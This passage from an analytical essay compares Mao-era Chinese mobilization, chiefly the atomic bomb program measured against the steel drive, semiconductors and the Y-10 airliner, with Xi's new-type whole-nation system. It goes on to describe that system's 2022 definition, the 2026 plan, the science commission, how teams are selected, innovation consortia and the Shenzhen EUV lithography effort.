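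China could not make chips well in large numbers. Wang Shouwu is said to have told Deng Xiaoping in 1977 that the country's 600 or more semiconductor factories together produced in a year a tenth of what one large Japanese plant produced in a month. A chip factory depends on its yield, the share of its chips that work, and yield improves with pure materials, very clean rooms and long practice. Because the work was spread over hundreds of small factories, none of them got enough practice. And by the time Chinese engineers had matched a foreign chip, its makers were selling a denser and cheaper one.

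Yet Chinese semiconductors were good enough for nuclear weapons work. In 1967 the Chinese Academy of Sciences finished a transistor computer, the 109C, and weapons scientists used it for about fifteen years. They needed a machine that worked, and it didn't matter how much it cost or whether it could be mass-produced.

The government approved the Y-10 airliner in 1970, and engineers in Shanghai designed a four-engine jet that resembled the Boeing 707 and used American engines. It first flew in September 1980 and later landed in Lhasa, one of the world's more difficult airports. By the standard applied to the bomb, it was a success. But an airliner also needs safety certification, spare parts and buyers, and the civil aviation authority, which then ran the national airline, preferred foreign aircraft. The project lost its political protectors before it found a customer, because Mao had died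 and the radical leaders who had dominated Shanghai had fallen from power. The government was also cutting its spending. The project ended in the mid-1980s with one aircraft flying. Lu has argued for years that abandoning it was a mistake, while critics reply that the design was already two decades out of date.

Civil nuclear power is the closest comparison, since it drew on the same ministry and much of the same science. Chen Ling, Sun Jun and Fu Yuhang (2024) trace fifty years of Chinese efforts to catch up in it. They describe a fragmented structure with fragmented goals, in which the government had to coordinate its own departments and the market at the same time. China's first home-designed nuclear power station, at Qinshan, began supplying the grid in December 1991, 27 years after the first bomb. Unlike a bomb, which has to work only once, a power station has to operate safely for decades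 and sell its electricity at a price someone will pay.

### The costs

The usual estimate of spending up to the first test is $4.1 billion, a figure that Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* attributes to Western experts. That is roughly 10 billion yuan at the official exchange rate of the time, about 2.46 yuan to the dollar. China's official accounts put all state spending from 1955 to 1964 at about 380 billion yuan, so the program took a little under 3 percent of it, an amount equal to about a sixth of declared defense spending over the same period. These shares are rough because the exchange rate was artificial and prices in a planned economy are a poor measure of real costs.

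Jiang lists low cost among the program's achievements. He compares the program with the Manhattan Project, which cost a little over $2 billion, but gives no figure for China's spending. Two billion dollars in the early 1940s was equivalent to about $3.5 billion in 1964. If the Western estimate is roughly correct, China therefore spent about as much as the United States had, from a far smaller economy.

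Barnett (1966), a US Army officer, used a better measure in *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?* He estimated the cost of building and running the necessary facilities, then converted it into the number of complete industrial plants China could have had for the same money. Even this probably understates the sacrifice, because the program took engineers, instruments and skilled workers that the rest of the economy could not replace at any price.

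The program continued through the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people by most estimates. The July 1961 order moved scientists, mining crews and physicians to the nuclear ministry during the famine. When officials argued that year about whether to continue, the foreign minister, Chen Yi, favored building the bomb even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers. Forced collectivization, excessive grain levies and the steel drive did far more than the bomb program to cause the famine, but the leaders knew that people were starving when they chose to go on. Chinese writers still debate the decision. Jiao and Sun (2025) review the disputes and defend the program because they think it secured the country's independence.

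During the Cultural Revolution the state turned on many of the people who had built the bomb. In August 1966 Zhou Enlai drew up a list of people to protect, and Mao approved it, but it covered only a few scientists, including Qian Xuesen. By September 1971 investigators had persecuted more than 4,000 staff at the nuclear center in Qinghai. Of these, over 310 were left permanently disabled, more than 40 killed themselves, and five were executed. Investigators treated many of those who had studied in the United States or Britain as spies, although the program had sought them out for their foreign training.

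Despite this effort, China produced few strategic weapons in the Mao period. By 1970 the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, while outside estimates put China's total below a hundred. Cheung finds that original innovation took place largely in research and development and, given the low output of weapons, does not appear to have carried over into production.

### Seven conditions of success

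The bomb program had seven features that plausibly explain why mobilization worked. The successes and failures above support some of them better than others.

1. *Others had shown the goal to be possible.* Four countries had tested atomic bombs before China did, and the United States had published an official outline of its own project in 1945. Liu Yudong (2019), who teaches at a Chinese military university, counts the avoidance of risk and the chance to follow others among the program's latecomer advantages. A leader who knows that a bomb can be built also knows that the money isn't going into a fantasy. How much this helped is open to dispute. The Manhattan Project succeeded without it, and France was slow to reach a hydrogen bomb even with it.

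2. *A test would show plainly whether China had reached it.* The explosion of 16 October 1964 left nothing to argue about, and the program had similar tests at earlier stages, such as the enrichment of the uranium. Bad news could therefore reach the top even in a political system that punished it. Hardly anyone disputes this condition, and the steel drive is strong evidence for it.

3. *The state was the only customer, and price mattered little.* This is close to what Li and Yu say about resources in the old whole-nation projects. It does not mean that money was unlimited, since the ministry had to stop building the plutonium line. It means that no buyer could compare the Chinese bomb with a cheaper foreign one and choose the other, as the airline did with the Y-10. Jiang's claim that the program was cheap would weaken this condition only slightly even if it were correct, because nobody had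 made cheapness the goal.

4. *The scientists had few other employers.* By the end of 1956 the state had taken over nearly all private industry. It assigned graduates to their jobs, and few people could leave the country. A physicist who refused a transfer had nowhere else to practice physics. Jiang explains the same obedience by patriotism, and the two are hard to tell apart in people who had no choice. The older scientists are the best evidence for his view, because many of them gave up careers abroad to return. Qian Xuesen is a less clear case, since the American authorities had stripped him of his security clearance and held him in the country for five years before he left.

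5. *The work could be divided and assigned.* Ministries could order a valve, a bridge or a chemical from a factory that had no idea what it was for. The program's theoretical core was harder to parcel out. The Bulletin describes a period known as the "100 days in Shanghai" as a milestone in the development of the hydrogen bomb. In those months of 1965 a small group under Yu Min worked together on a computer there until it found a design that would work. Liu Yudong also credits "technical democracy", the practice of letting scientists argue over technical questions regardless of rank. An order from above could bring such a group together and feed it, but could not tell it the answer. This condition therefore holds for the engineering and is doubtful for the most original part of the science.

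6. *Top leaders protected the project for years.* Mao and Zhou kept it going through the famine and the dispute of 1961–62, and China tested its hydrogen bomb a year into the Cultural Revolution. Their protection did much more for the project than for the people working on it. It also depended on who was in power. Under Deng Xiaoping, according to Cheung, the government drastically cut funding for strategic technology programs.

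7. *A few working units were enough.* A country with a dozen deliverable bombs can already make an enemy hesitate, so China could do without the mass production that defeated its chip makers. Low output has two possible explanations, however. Cheung's account suggests that factories could not follow where the researchers led. It is also possible that the leaders wanted only a small deterrent and stopped when they had one. On either reading the program met its purpose with very few weapons.

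The failed projects had some of these features too, which helps in judging how much each one mattered.

| Condition | Bomb | Steel drive | Semiconductors | Y-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Others had done it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Plain test of success | Yes | No | For single devices, not for the industry | For flight, not for airline service |
| 3. Only the state bought, at any price | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No, the airline could buy abroad |
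| 4. Few other employers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Divisible work | Mostly | Yes, but to untrained people | Yes, but over too many factories | Yes |
| 6. Years of protection | Yes | No | Uneven | No |
| 7. A few units were enough | Yes | No | Only for the weapons program | No |

The first and fourth conditions held in all four cases, so they cannot be what set the bomb apart, though they may still have been necessary. The seventh condition most clearly distinguishes the bomb from the other cases. It also explains why, within the semiconductor case, the computer for the weapons scientists succeeded while the rest of the industry stalled. Four cases are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that the small number of bombs required contributed more to the program's success than Jiang acknowledged when he credited socialist mobilization.

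## What the new-type whole-nation system means

The old whole-nation system produced a small number of weapons for a state that would take them at almost any price. Xi wants the new-type system to produce chips, software and machine tools that companies will choose to buy. That is closer to the kind of work Mao-era mobilization failed at. Officials were using the name before Xi came to power, but at first they meant something less ambitious.

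### From megaprojects to Party doctrine

The name grew out of a national science plan for 2006 to 2020. Its drafters wrote that China could not buy real core technologies in fields vital to its economy and national security, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025), an annotated translation from a Party handbook. Under the plan, the government launched 16 megaprojects, large research programs in fields such as chips, nuclear power and passenger aircraft. It had to run them in an economy where officials could no longer assign every engineer and factory.

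In September 2008 Zhong Shuhua, a professor of public administration, proposed a "whole-nation system for science and technology" at a science ministry hearing, and published a long paper on it the next year. HUST, his university in Wuhan, credits him with wide influence, though it may be biased in his favor. It also notes that the government's list of economic reforms for 2010 called for exploring and improving such a system.

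The word "new-type" was in official use by February 2011. In *在2011年全国科技工作会议上的讲话*, a speech to the country's science officials, Liu Yandong (2011), the state councillor responsible for science, reported fresh progress in exploring a new-type whole-nation system "under market-economy conditions". As evidence, she cited only some new research bases and teams, and separate administrative and technical lines of management within the megaprojects. The national science plan for 2011–2015 tied the system to the same megaprojects, which covered chipmaking equipment, water pollution and genetically modified crops. The plan called for government, industry, universities, research institutes and users to work together. In June 2011 the science ministry's megaproject office held a seminar in Shanghai on the term, so officials were probably still working out what it meant.

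Xi gave the new-type system more weight in 2019. In February he met the team behind Chang'e-4, the first spacecraft to land on the far side of the moon, and called their mission another vivid example of exploring the system. In May the United States restricted sales of American technology to Huawei, the telecommunications company. In October the Central Committee, at its fourth plenum, called for building the system "for key core technologies under a socialist market economy". Johnson connects the doctrine's appearance at this time with Beijing's fear of exclusion from American-led technology networks. That fear explains why the leadership promoted the idea in 2019, but the idea began as a way to manage research programs. The leadership later made it a means of protecting China from foreign pressure.

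Cheung writes that the pandemic paused the rollout until 2022. Speeches and plans about the system continued in the meantime. Xi told the country's leading scientists in May 2021 that the state must organize major innovation, and the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for improving the system, as Meng and Pan note in a Japanese-language study of Chinese science policy. In April 2022 the office of the Party's national security commission issued the security handbook, which called for twisting government, market and society "into one rope". In September 2022 Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's reform commission that adopted a set of opinions on the system, which contain its fullest official definition.

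### The 2022 definition

The opinions call the system "an organizational model and operating mechanism", in Cheung's translation. It is therefore a way of running projects, and no single agency or budget has that name. The rest of the definition has seven parts.

- *"Oriented toward the major needs of the country."* The Party leadership decides what those needs are. A project can qualify without any prospect of profit.
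- *"Key core technologies and 'bottleneck' areas."* The Center for Strategic Translation explains that officials use "key core technologies" for anything that promises a critical strategic advantage to the country that controls it, and most often for things that Chinese firms cannot make without foreign help. A bottleneck is a chokepoint technology. In 2018 a newspaper close to the science ministry described 35 of them. The opinions also want teams for fields where China could move first, so the target includes getting ahead as well as catching up.
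- *"The decisive role of the market in resource allocation."* Read literally, prices and investors should determine where money and engineers go. This is hard to square with the first two parts, because a chokepoint often exists precisely because the market preferred to import.
- *"Better utilizes the role of the government."* The handbook's version is that the state organizes major innovation.
- *"The mechanism for implementing responsibilities."* Somebody has to answer for the result, as ministers did to the Central Special Commission.
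- *"The vast domestic market demand."* Chinese buyers can give a new chip or program its first orders while it is still worse than the foreign one. The Y-10 airliner had no such customer.
- *"National strategic science and technology forces and social resources."* The first group includes national laboratories, research universities and leading technology companies. Johnson puts Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in it. "Social resources" covers other private firms, local governments, policy banks and even venture capital platforms.

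The opinions describe the system's novelty as a better combination of "a proactive government and an efficient market", and call for self-reliance to coexist with international cooperation. They don't specify which should prevail in a conflict. If a private company can earn more by buying a foreign component than by helping to develop a Chinese one, an official could cite the market's decisive role to justify leaving the company alone, or the country's major needs to justify pressuring it.

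### What Beijing says is new

Chinese writers make four main claims for the new system: markets allocate resources, teams compete for tasks, firms help set the agenda, and money comes from outside the state budget. The claim about competition is the easiest to support. Cheung cites Hu Yongshun, who wrote in the official magazine *Liaowang* in January 2020 that the state used to give a project to a single research organization in one industry, but that project teams are now formed competitively from several industries. In the Chang'e-4 program, for example, organizations outside the aerospace industry could bid for research work.

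Hu's account of the past is wrong about the bomb program, whose leaders already assembled large teams from many fields. Having team members compete for their places is a more convincing innovation, because the Mao-era state assigned people to teams.

There is less evidence that firms set the agenda. Party writers whom Johnson summarizes treat companies as co-creators of national strategy and want evaluators to judge a project partly by its real-world use. A 2021 law encourages firms, institutes and universities to form research alliances "in accordance with market mechanisms" and to share the risks and results, but encouraging a company to join an alliance doesn't give it a say in the alliance's purpose. Groenewegen-Lau, who read high-level policy documents and commentaries from the period, also found large private companies strikingly absent from Beijing's long-term vision, despite their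 contributions to Chinese innovation.

The new system is meant to rely less on state funding, but not all of the new sources are private. The state owns China's policy banks and many of its venture funds. A loan from one of them is outside the government's annual budget, but the public still bears much of the loss if the project fails.

Groenewegen-Lau compares the arrangement to China's Olympic program, which Chinese people also call a whole-nation system. Many athletes train and compete locally, the state picks the best, and foreign competition tests them. In industry, exports take the place of medals. Beijing also lets Apple and Tesla sell in China under controlled conditions and watches how much of the market their Chinese competitors win. Exports and market share give the leadership a measure that local officials cannot easily falsify, which the steel drive of 1958 lacked. This measure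 works only for products that Chinese companies can export or sell against a foreign rival.

### Other ways of organizing the same work

| Model | Who sets the goal | Who does the work | Who pays | Who takes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old whole-nation system | Party leadership | State bodies, under orders | State budget | The state |
| Central planning | Planners, through output targets | State factories | State budget | Other state bodies |
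| Ordinary industrial subsidy | Government picks an industry, firms pick products | Any firm that qualifies | Firms, with state help | Customers |
| Manhattan and Apollo | US political leaders | Government laboratories and contractors | Federal budget | The US government |
| New-type whole-nation system | Party leadership, with some advice from firms | State and private bodies, some of them chosen by competition | State budget, banks, investors and firms | The state or customers |

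The old whole-nation system was distinct from central planning, though the two existed together and are easy to confuse. Central planning spread resources over thousands of output targets, and the whole-nation system took resources out of the plan for a few urgent tasks. The new-type system has to get them from a market instead, and their owners may want to be paid.

An ordinary subsidy rewards firms for being in a favored industry. A government might pay carmakers a fixed sum for each electric car they sell, regardless of which company sells it or how its battery works. Under the new-type system, at least on paper, a particular team takes on a particular technical problem and is accountable for solving it. In practice, a company can receive both kinds of support for the same product.

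Private participation is new for China, but the Manhattan Project and Apollo also used private companies. DuPont built the Manhattan Project's plutonium plants under contract, and firms competed to build the Apollo spacecraft. Each project had a single goal, though, and neither had to find paying customers. The Manhattan Project closed within two years of the war's end, and Apollo's last crew returned from the moon in 1972. The new-type system has no end date and covers dozens of technologies, many of which will have to sell. It is more like a permanent policy for starting such projects than like either project itself.

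### Five hard cases

Xi himself used the Chang'e-4 lunar mission as an example of the new system, but it looks much like the old one, except that outsiders could bid for parts of the work. The mission met a national goal, and the state took responsibility for it. It also carried German and Swedish instruments, which fits the opinions' aim of foreign cooperation. But the far side of the moon was not a chokepoint, and market demand played almost no part in the decision to go there.

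Covid vaccines fit the definition better. The need was obvious, Beijing backed several technical approaches at once, and the state bought the doses. Both the state company Sinopharm and the private company Sinovac had vaccines in use within about a year. Johnson lists the pandemic response among the successes Beijing credits to the system. Sinopharm and Sinovac both used inactivated virus, a method many decades old. Chinese regulators did not authorize a domestic vaccine based on messenger RNA, the newer technique behind the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, until March 2023. The system was therefore slower with a technology China did not already have. The United States also paid private companies in advance to develop and make vaccines, so the approach was not unique to China.

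Electric cars are harder to classify. The 2011–2015 plan mentions the new-type system in its chapter on megaprojects but covers electric cars in the next chapter, on emerging industries. The planners wanted a million electric vehicles on the road by 2015, but China had about 580,000 by then. Sales grew enormously after that, helped by subsidies and by competition among private companies such as BYD. Groenewegen-Lau credits returnees from overseas and local entrepreneurs, who built on ideas and components that others had pioneered. The case is closer to an industrial subsidy that eventually worked than to an assigned task, though it did rely on the "vast domestic market demand" in the definition.

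Huawei did some of its research inside the system and much of it outside. The wireless megaproject supported work on mobile networks, and Groenewegen-Lau counts Huawei's 5G equipment among the megaprojects' successes. But Huawei also spent about 180 billion yuan of its own money on research and development in 2024, roughly a fifth of its revenue. After the American restrictions, it needed Chinese components to stay in business, regardless of what Beijing wanted. When a company solves a national problem because its survival depends on it, and funds the work itself, that work can count as a "social resource" under the definition, but the system did not necessarily cause it.

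DeepSeek is the clearest exception. The AI company grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its research, and there is no public evidence that any ministry assigned it to build the models that made it famous in early 2025. If the new-type whole-nation system covers only work the state assigns, DeepSeek's breakthrough happened outside it. A looser definition could include DeepSeek because the company used Chinese engineers, met a national need and later received official praise.

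The definition excludes some things, such as a food delivery app or a video game with no bearing on national power. But it excludes very little that turns out to matter, because officials can identify a major need after the fact. Groenewegen-Lau points out that Beijing has not published an authoritative list of core technologies or of the organizations responsible for each. Outsiders therefore often cannot check whether a success was ever an assigned task. Officials also do not publish a list of failures. BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, now appears among the new-type system's achievements, although it began in the 1990s, before anyone spoke of a new-type system.

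A fairer test would count a success only if the state had named the task and a responsible organization before the result was known. Chang'e-4, the vaccines, and part of Huawei's work on 5G would pass. Electric cars would pass as industrial policy but not as an assigned breakthrough, and DeepSeek would fail. The test could also identify failures, since an organization can miss a goal set in advance.

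### What kind of system it is

Scholars disagree about who controls the system. Johnson argues that the Party does. Xi and the Central Committee set the goals, and everyone else, including private firms, must coordinate under them. He does not call this central planning. Firms have initiative and markets allocate money, but political incentives align both with what the Party has already decided.

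Kristy Loke, an independent researcher writing in DigiChina's forum on Xi's April 2025 speech, thinks that Beijing gives strong organizational and financial support but accepts that the market, not the government, delivers core breakthroughs. In her view, DeepSeek's success did not change this strategy, and the state's role in AI will be "pivotal but measured". Her account is compatible with Johnson's as long as companies want to do what the Party wants. If a company does not, Johnson's view implies that the Party would make it comply, while Loke's implies that the government would hesitate to damage the source of its breakthroughs.

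The official texts support Johnson's account of who chooses the goals, but they cannot show how often the Party enforces its choice. The record of electric cars and DeepSeek supports Loke's account of where many of the results have come from.

Cheung focuses more on what has survived from Mao's time. He describes two versions of an authoritarian mobilization model. The first was selective, centralized and mostly imitative outside the weapons programs. The second, under Xi, keeps central control and mobilization but aims at original innovation and at making China strong in all areas. He writes that selectivity stopped being a core feature before Xi took over, when Beijing responded to the 1999 embassy bombing by starting numerous high-technology weapons programs. He considers the revised model highly capable. The loss of selectivity is still a reason for doubt, because the bomb program benefited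 greatly from having few other programs compete for its leaders' attention.

In *The new whole state system*, first published online in 2022, Zhang and Lan (2023) examine how the state itself has changed. They studied technology companies owned by Tsinghua University and date the new system from the mid-2000s, which is consistent with its origin in the megaprojects. They argue that in both the old period and the new, the central government tried to graft a centralized innovation system onto a decentralized structure of government. The newer methods are state-led financial investment and a blending of state and private organizations. Their account describes the funding better than the others do. It also helps explain why it is so hard to tell who holds power, because a company with a university owner, private managers and state-backed lenders is neither an arm of the Party nor an independent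 business.

Groenewegen-Lau doubts that there is much of a system yet. He found policy scattered across many overlapping programs and no clear priorities in research funding or patents. He suggests that official appeals to the whole nation serve mainly to push academics and companies to work together on bottlenecks. His evidence runs only to early 2024, but nothing in the 2022 definition contradicts it, because a government can adopt a doctrine of concentration without managing to carry it out.

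### The doctrine in the 2026 plan

The leadership most recently restated the system in full in the 15th Five-Year Plan. In Chapter 8, the planners promise to improve the system and take "unconventional measures" to win decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears in the chapter's next section, on strategic frontiers. The English wording is from EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation from a project on Chinese legal reform.

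They do not define "unconventional measures", which could cover anything from faster approvals to orders that override ordinary budgets. The specific methods in the chapter are milder. Officials are to refine open competitions for key projects, test prizes and subsidies that pay after the work is done, and put new technologies into use early so that engineers can improve them. Paying afterward shifts the risk to the research team, and a large company can bear that risk more easily than a small one.

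The planners also promise a national list of critical and emerging technologies. Publishing it would answer part of Groenewegen-Lau's complaint, though its length will matter. Six fields are fewer than the roughly 50 technologies some researchers counted earlier, but "advanced materials" alone could include hundreds of projects. The chapter's frontier science program adds nuclear fusion, brain science, new drugs and polar exploration. This supports Cheung's view that Beijing has stopped being very selective.

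Under Chapter 9, scientists are to get more freedom to choose technical routes, spend research funds and draw on resources. The leadership would still set the goals, as it did in the bomb program, when it left the choice of implosion to the weapons institute.

Chapter 10 of the plan, on companies, comes closest to the claim that firms help set the agenda. It gives enterprises the "principal role" in making innovation decisions, spending on research, organizing it and using its results. They are to take a larger part in major national decisions on science and carry out more national tasks. A company that leads a task should have more freedom to choose the technical route and its partners and to distribute the funds. The planners also promise larger tax deductions for research, more government purchases of Chinese innovations, and easier access to venture capital and the bond market.

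If officials grant these powers, a company that controls the partners and the money can run a project, whereas a Mao-era factory could only fill orders. But the planners promise companies more participation in national decisions without giving them a vote or a veto. They also don't distinguish between private and state-owned "enterprises," so a ministry could carry out most of the chapter by giving the leading role to companies whose chief executives the Party already appoints.

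## How a task is chosen, funded and assigned

The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, has made national research decisions since March 2023, although the 15th Five-Year Plan offers companies a larger part in them. *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian 2023) describes the commission as the highest authority in Chinese science policy. Its meetings and most of its members' names are secret. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from ministries and provinces that mentioned it while announcing something else.

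### The commission and its office

The commission replaced four coordinating groups. The longest-running was a State Council group chaired by the premier, so the reform moved authority from the government to the Party. Cheung lists the commission's official duties as deliberating on national science strategies and plans, strengthening the Party's leadership of science, deciding on strategic tasks and major research projects, and coordinating the national laboratories and other strategic forces. He thinks deciding on tasks probably matters most, but he isn't sure whether the commission draws up new tasks or mainly carries out an existing list of one or two dozen.

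The commission's director is Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee. He spent the first two decades of his career at a materials research institute in Shanghai and was later Xi's chief of staff. His role became public only in June 2024, fifteen months after the commission was created. Xi still has the final say, because the commission reports to him directly or through the bodies he leads.

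The only other member known for certain is the minister of natural resources, whose ministry disclosed it. Cheung infers that the membership is broad, since that ministry is not among the most important for science. If the commission is much larger than the 15-member Central Special Commission, it would be harder to settle anything in a meeting. However, *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich, 2024) found signs of a smaller standing group that can act without the rest. The full commission seems to meet about four times a year.

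The Ministry of Science and Technology does the daily work. According to MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024), the 2023 reform took project management away from the ministry and made the rest of the ministry the commission's executive office. Cheung writes that the ministry kept responsibility for national major projects, the national laboratories and the main foundation for basic research. Both accounts can be true if the ministry supervises whole programs while others run the individual projects.

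By mid-2024, more than ten provinces had set up their own commissions. In many of them, the Party secretary and the governor serve as joint directors, which is meant to make science a higher priority for the province. Goodrich read reports of the commissions' meetings and found that their main concerns, chokepoint technologies and Party leadership, were the same as in Beijing.

The arrangement looks much the same in 2026. In January, Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) still called Ding the commission's director, and *Key Sci-tech Tasks Set for 2026* (Li and Liu, 2026) reported that Yin Hejun, the science minister, presented the work report at the same conference. In July, Ding told the country's leading scientists to use the new-type whole-nation system to make breakthroughs in core technologies (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation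 of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance*, 2026).

### From proposal to review

A proposal can start with a ministry, a province, an academy or a group of executives. For a national plan, the commission collects competing views and seeks agreement, the science ministry writes the detail, and the Politburo Standing Committee approves the result. The commission can approve a single project itself, as it did for a major project on exploring and mining minerals deep underground, which China's geological survey disclosed. In 2024 the energy agency announced another major project, on smart electricity grids. Neither was on the government's original list of megaprojects, so Beijing is adding tasks as well as finishing old ones. Smaller approvals seem to go to the commission's office, which authorized a laboratory in Xinjiang for extracting oil from very deep rock.

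Funding comes from several sources. The finance ministry allocates central funds, and the commission reviewed and approved the ministry's rules for central funding of local science. Provinces and cities add their own programs, and state companies also pay for a great deal of research. Centrally owned companies spent 890 billion yuan on research and development in the first eleven months of 2025, according to 刘's report *2026年,中央企业将更好催生新质生产力* in the science ministry's newspaper. Even an official with access to the state budget would struggle to work out a task's full cost when part of it is in company accounts.

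Ministries send the commission's office a report on their science projects every six months. The office and the finance ministry also review the main national research program from time to time. The half-yearly reports are a weak check because the ministries are reporting on their own projects. Many research projects also have no test as clear as the uranium measurements at Lanzhou until someone tries to use the result.

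### Ways of picking a team

Jiangsu, a rich province next to Shanghai, publishes its procedure in some detail. For 2026 it chose eight fields, including AI, integrated circuits and 6G mobile networks. 江苏省科学技术厅's *关于印发《2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南》及组织申报项目的通知* (2026), the province's call for proposals, divides each major project into three to five linked parts, each of which must be carried out by a different organization. The lead applicant must take one part itself, so it can't collect the grant and pass all the work to others. Its affiliated companies can't apply for the other parts. Projects usually last three years.

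The province uses three methods to select teams:

- *Open bidding.* The Chinese name, 揭榜挂帅, means roughly "take down the notice and take command". Officials publish a problem and what a solution must do, and organizations bid to solve it. This suits a task where officials can describe the result they want but don't know who can produce it.
- *Directed assignment.* Officials name the organization. This is closest to Mao-era practice, and it makes sense when only one team has the equipment or when the work is secret.
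- *Competitive selection.* Teams submit proposals and reviewers choose the best, as most research funders do elsewhere.

Officials also use what they call "horse racing" (赛马), in which they fund several teams on the same problem and drop the weaker ones after a review. If three teams each have an independent one-in-three chance of success, the probability that all three fail is (2/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 30 percent. Funding three teams instead of one therefore raises the chance of at least one success from 33 to 70 percent, but officials must pay for all three until the review. The chances are rarely independent, however. If all three teams need a mirror that nobody in China can make, they will probably fail together, and funding the second and third teams adds very little to the chance of success.

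The 15th plan promises to test prizes and payment after delivery. With either, the government doesn't have to predict who will succeed, but it must define success before the work begins and find a judge with no stake in the result. This is fairly easy for a laser that must reach a given power, but much harder for research whose value may appear years later in another field.

### Innovation consortia

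Officials often give a large task to an innovation consortium, a group of firms, universities and institutes. Cheung, drawing on Chinese research, describes three types of consortium.

| Type | Who forms it | Who leads it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level (高能级) | Central state agencies | A state-owned company that the agencies choose | Urgent national tasks, such as carbon fiber and core electronic components |
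| Industry-university-research (产学研深度融合) | Central or local bodies | Varies | Basic and applied research that industry needs, and bringing the results to market |
| General (一般) | Local governments and companies | Local bodies or companies, some of them private | Mostly commercial goals |

There are thousands of consortia at the provincial level and below, nearly all of the general type. At the central level, Cheung counts 24 under SASAC, the state-assets regulator, most of them high-level. In December 2025 SASAC reported 23, which had added more than 100 members that year and had over 1,000 joint projects under way. They average more than 40 projects each, so a team's place in a consortium doesn't mean that it has the leadership's attention.

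Central state-owned companies lead the central consortia, and private companies take part as members. A 2022 government plan for improving companies' technology described the consortia as joint work between central state-owned companies and leading private technology firms, which makes their roles sound more equal than they are. The obvious reason to put a state-owned company in charge is that the Party controls its head's career, but the company may know less about the problem than some of the members it is supposed to direct.

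### The lithography project in Shenzhen

A chip factory uses lithography machines to print circuits on silicon with light. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer circuits. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type, use light of 193 nanometers or more, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors. It makes the light by firing lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, at around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

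Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The story relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese authorities responded to it. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and is crude compared with ASML's. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip.

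State media have identified Ding as the official in charge of the wider chip strategy that includes the project. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. Huawei is an unusual choice for this role because it is not state-owned and says that its employees own it. But it was a good choice, because few companies would gain more from a Chinese EUV machine. Huawei designs chips for its own phones and computers, and US restrictions have cut it off from the best foreign factories.

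Reuters' sources thought that copying the EUV machine would have been nearly impossible without ASML veterans. A national recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Recruiters looked especially for Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, since they knew the company's secrets and had fewer professional ties. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, went to a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Another of the Academy's institutes, in Changchun, worked out how to get the light into the prototype's optical system.

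About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a part gets a bonus. Buyers get parts from older ASML machines and secondhand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the customer's identity.

One new recruit received a bonus and an identification card with a false name, then recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using false names. Huawei employees on chip teams often sleep at work and cannot go home during the week. Managers keep the teams apart, so engineers on one team do not know what the others are doing.

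The government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the technology didn't produce commercial chips until 2019. China's engineers have the great advantage of knowing that the technology works, and some of them know how it works. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the project was certainly feasible and that the open question was how long it would take. The target is also easier to meet than it sounds, because a prototype can produce a few working chips long before a factory could rely on a machine like it to run continuously.

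### What happened to the project in 2026

No report in 2026 has shown a chip made with the prototype. Earlier stories circulated in Chinese media that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV in 2025 and mass production in 2026, but according to Tom's Hardware, no primary source ever confirmed them.

In March some of the most senior people in the Chinese chip industry, including the heads of the equipment maker Naura and the memory-chip maker YMTC, complained about coordination in an article whose first author was Wang Yangyuan, a co-founder of SMIC. They called the sector "small, scattered and weak", according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. They wrote that an ASML machine has 100,000 components from 5,000 suppliers, and that ASML's job is to put them together. According to Pan and Chen of Reuters, they said separate Chinese institutions had made breakthroughs in light sources,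 optics and the stage that holds the silicon, but nobody had combined these into a complete system. They asked the government to create a Chinese ASML with central control of money and staff.

That is hard to reconcile with a prototype that had been running for a year. The authors may not have known about the prototype, may have been unable to mention it, or may have meant a machine that a factory could use, in which case both accounts would be true. In any case, industry leaders did not think the new commission had solved the problem after three years.

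Work on the older DUV technology made more progress and was more centrally controlled. In July Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a little-known state-owned company in Shanghai, Aishengna, was leading an effort to produce advanced DUV machines. It has 7 billion yuan in registered capital from two state shareholders and had absorbed teams from two lithography companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still needed testing and were far behind ASML's, but they would be useful if foreign governments tightened their controls. A bill introduced in the US Congress in April would ban selling machines of this type to leading Chinese chipmakers and servicing those they already own.

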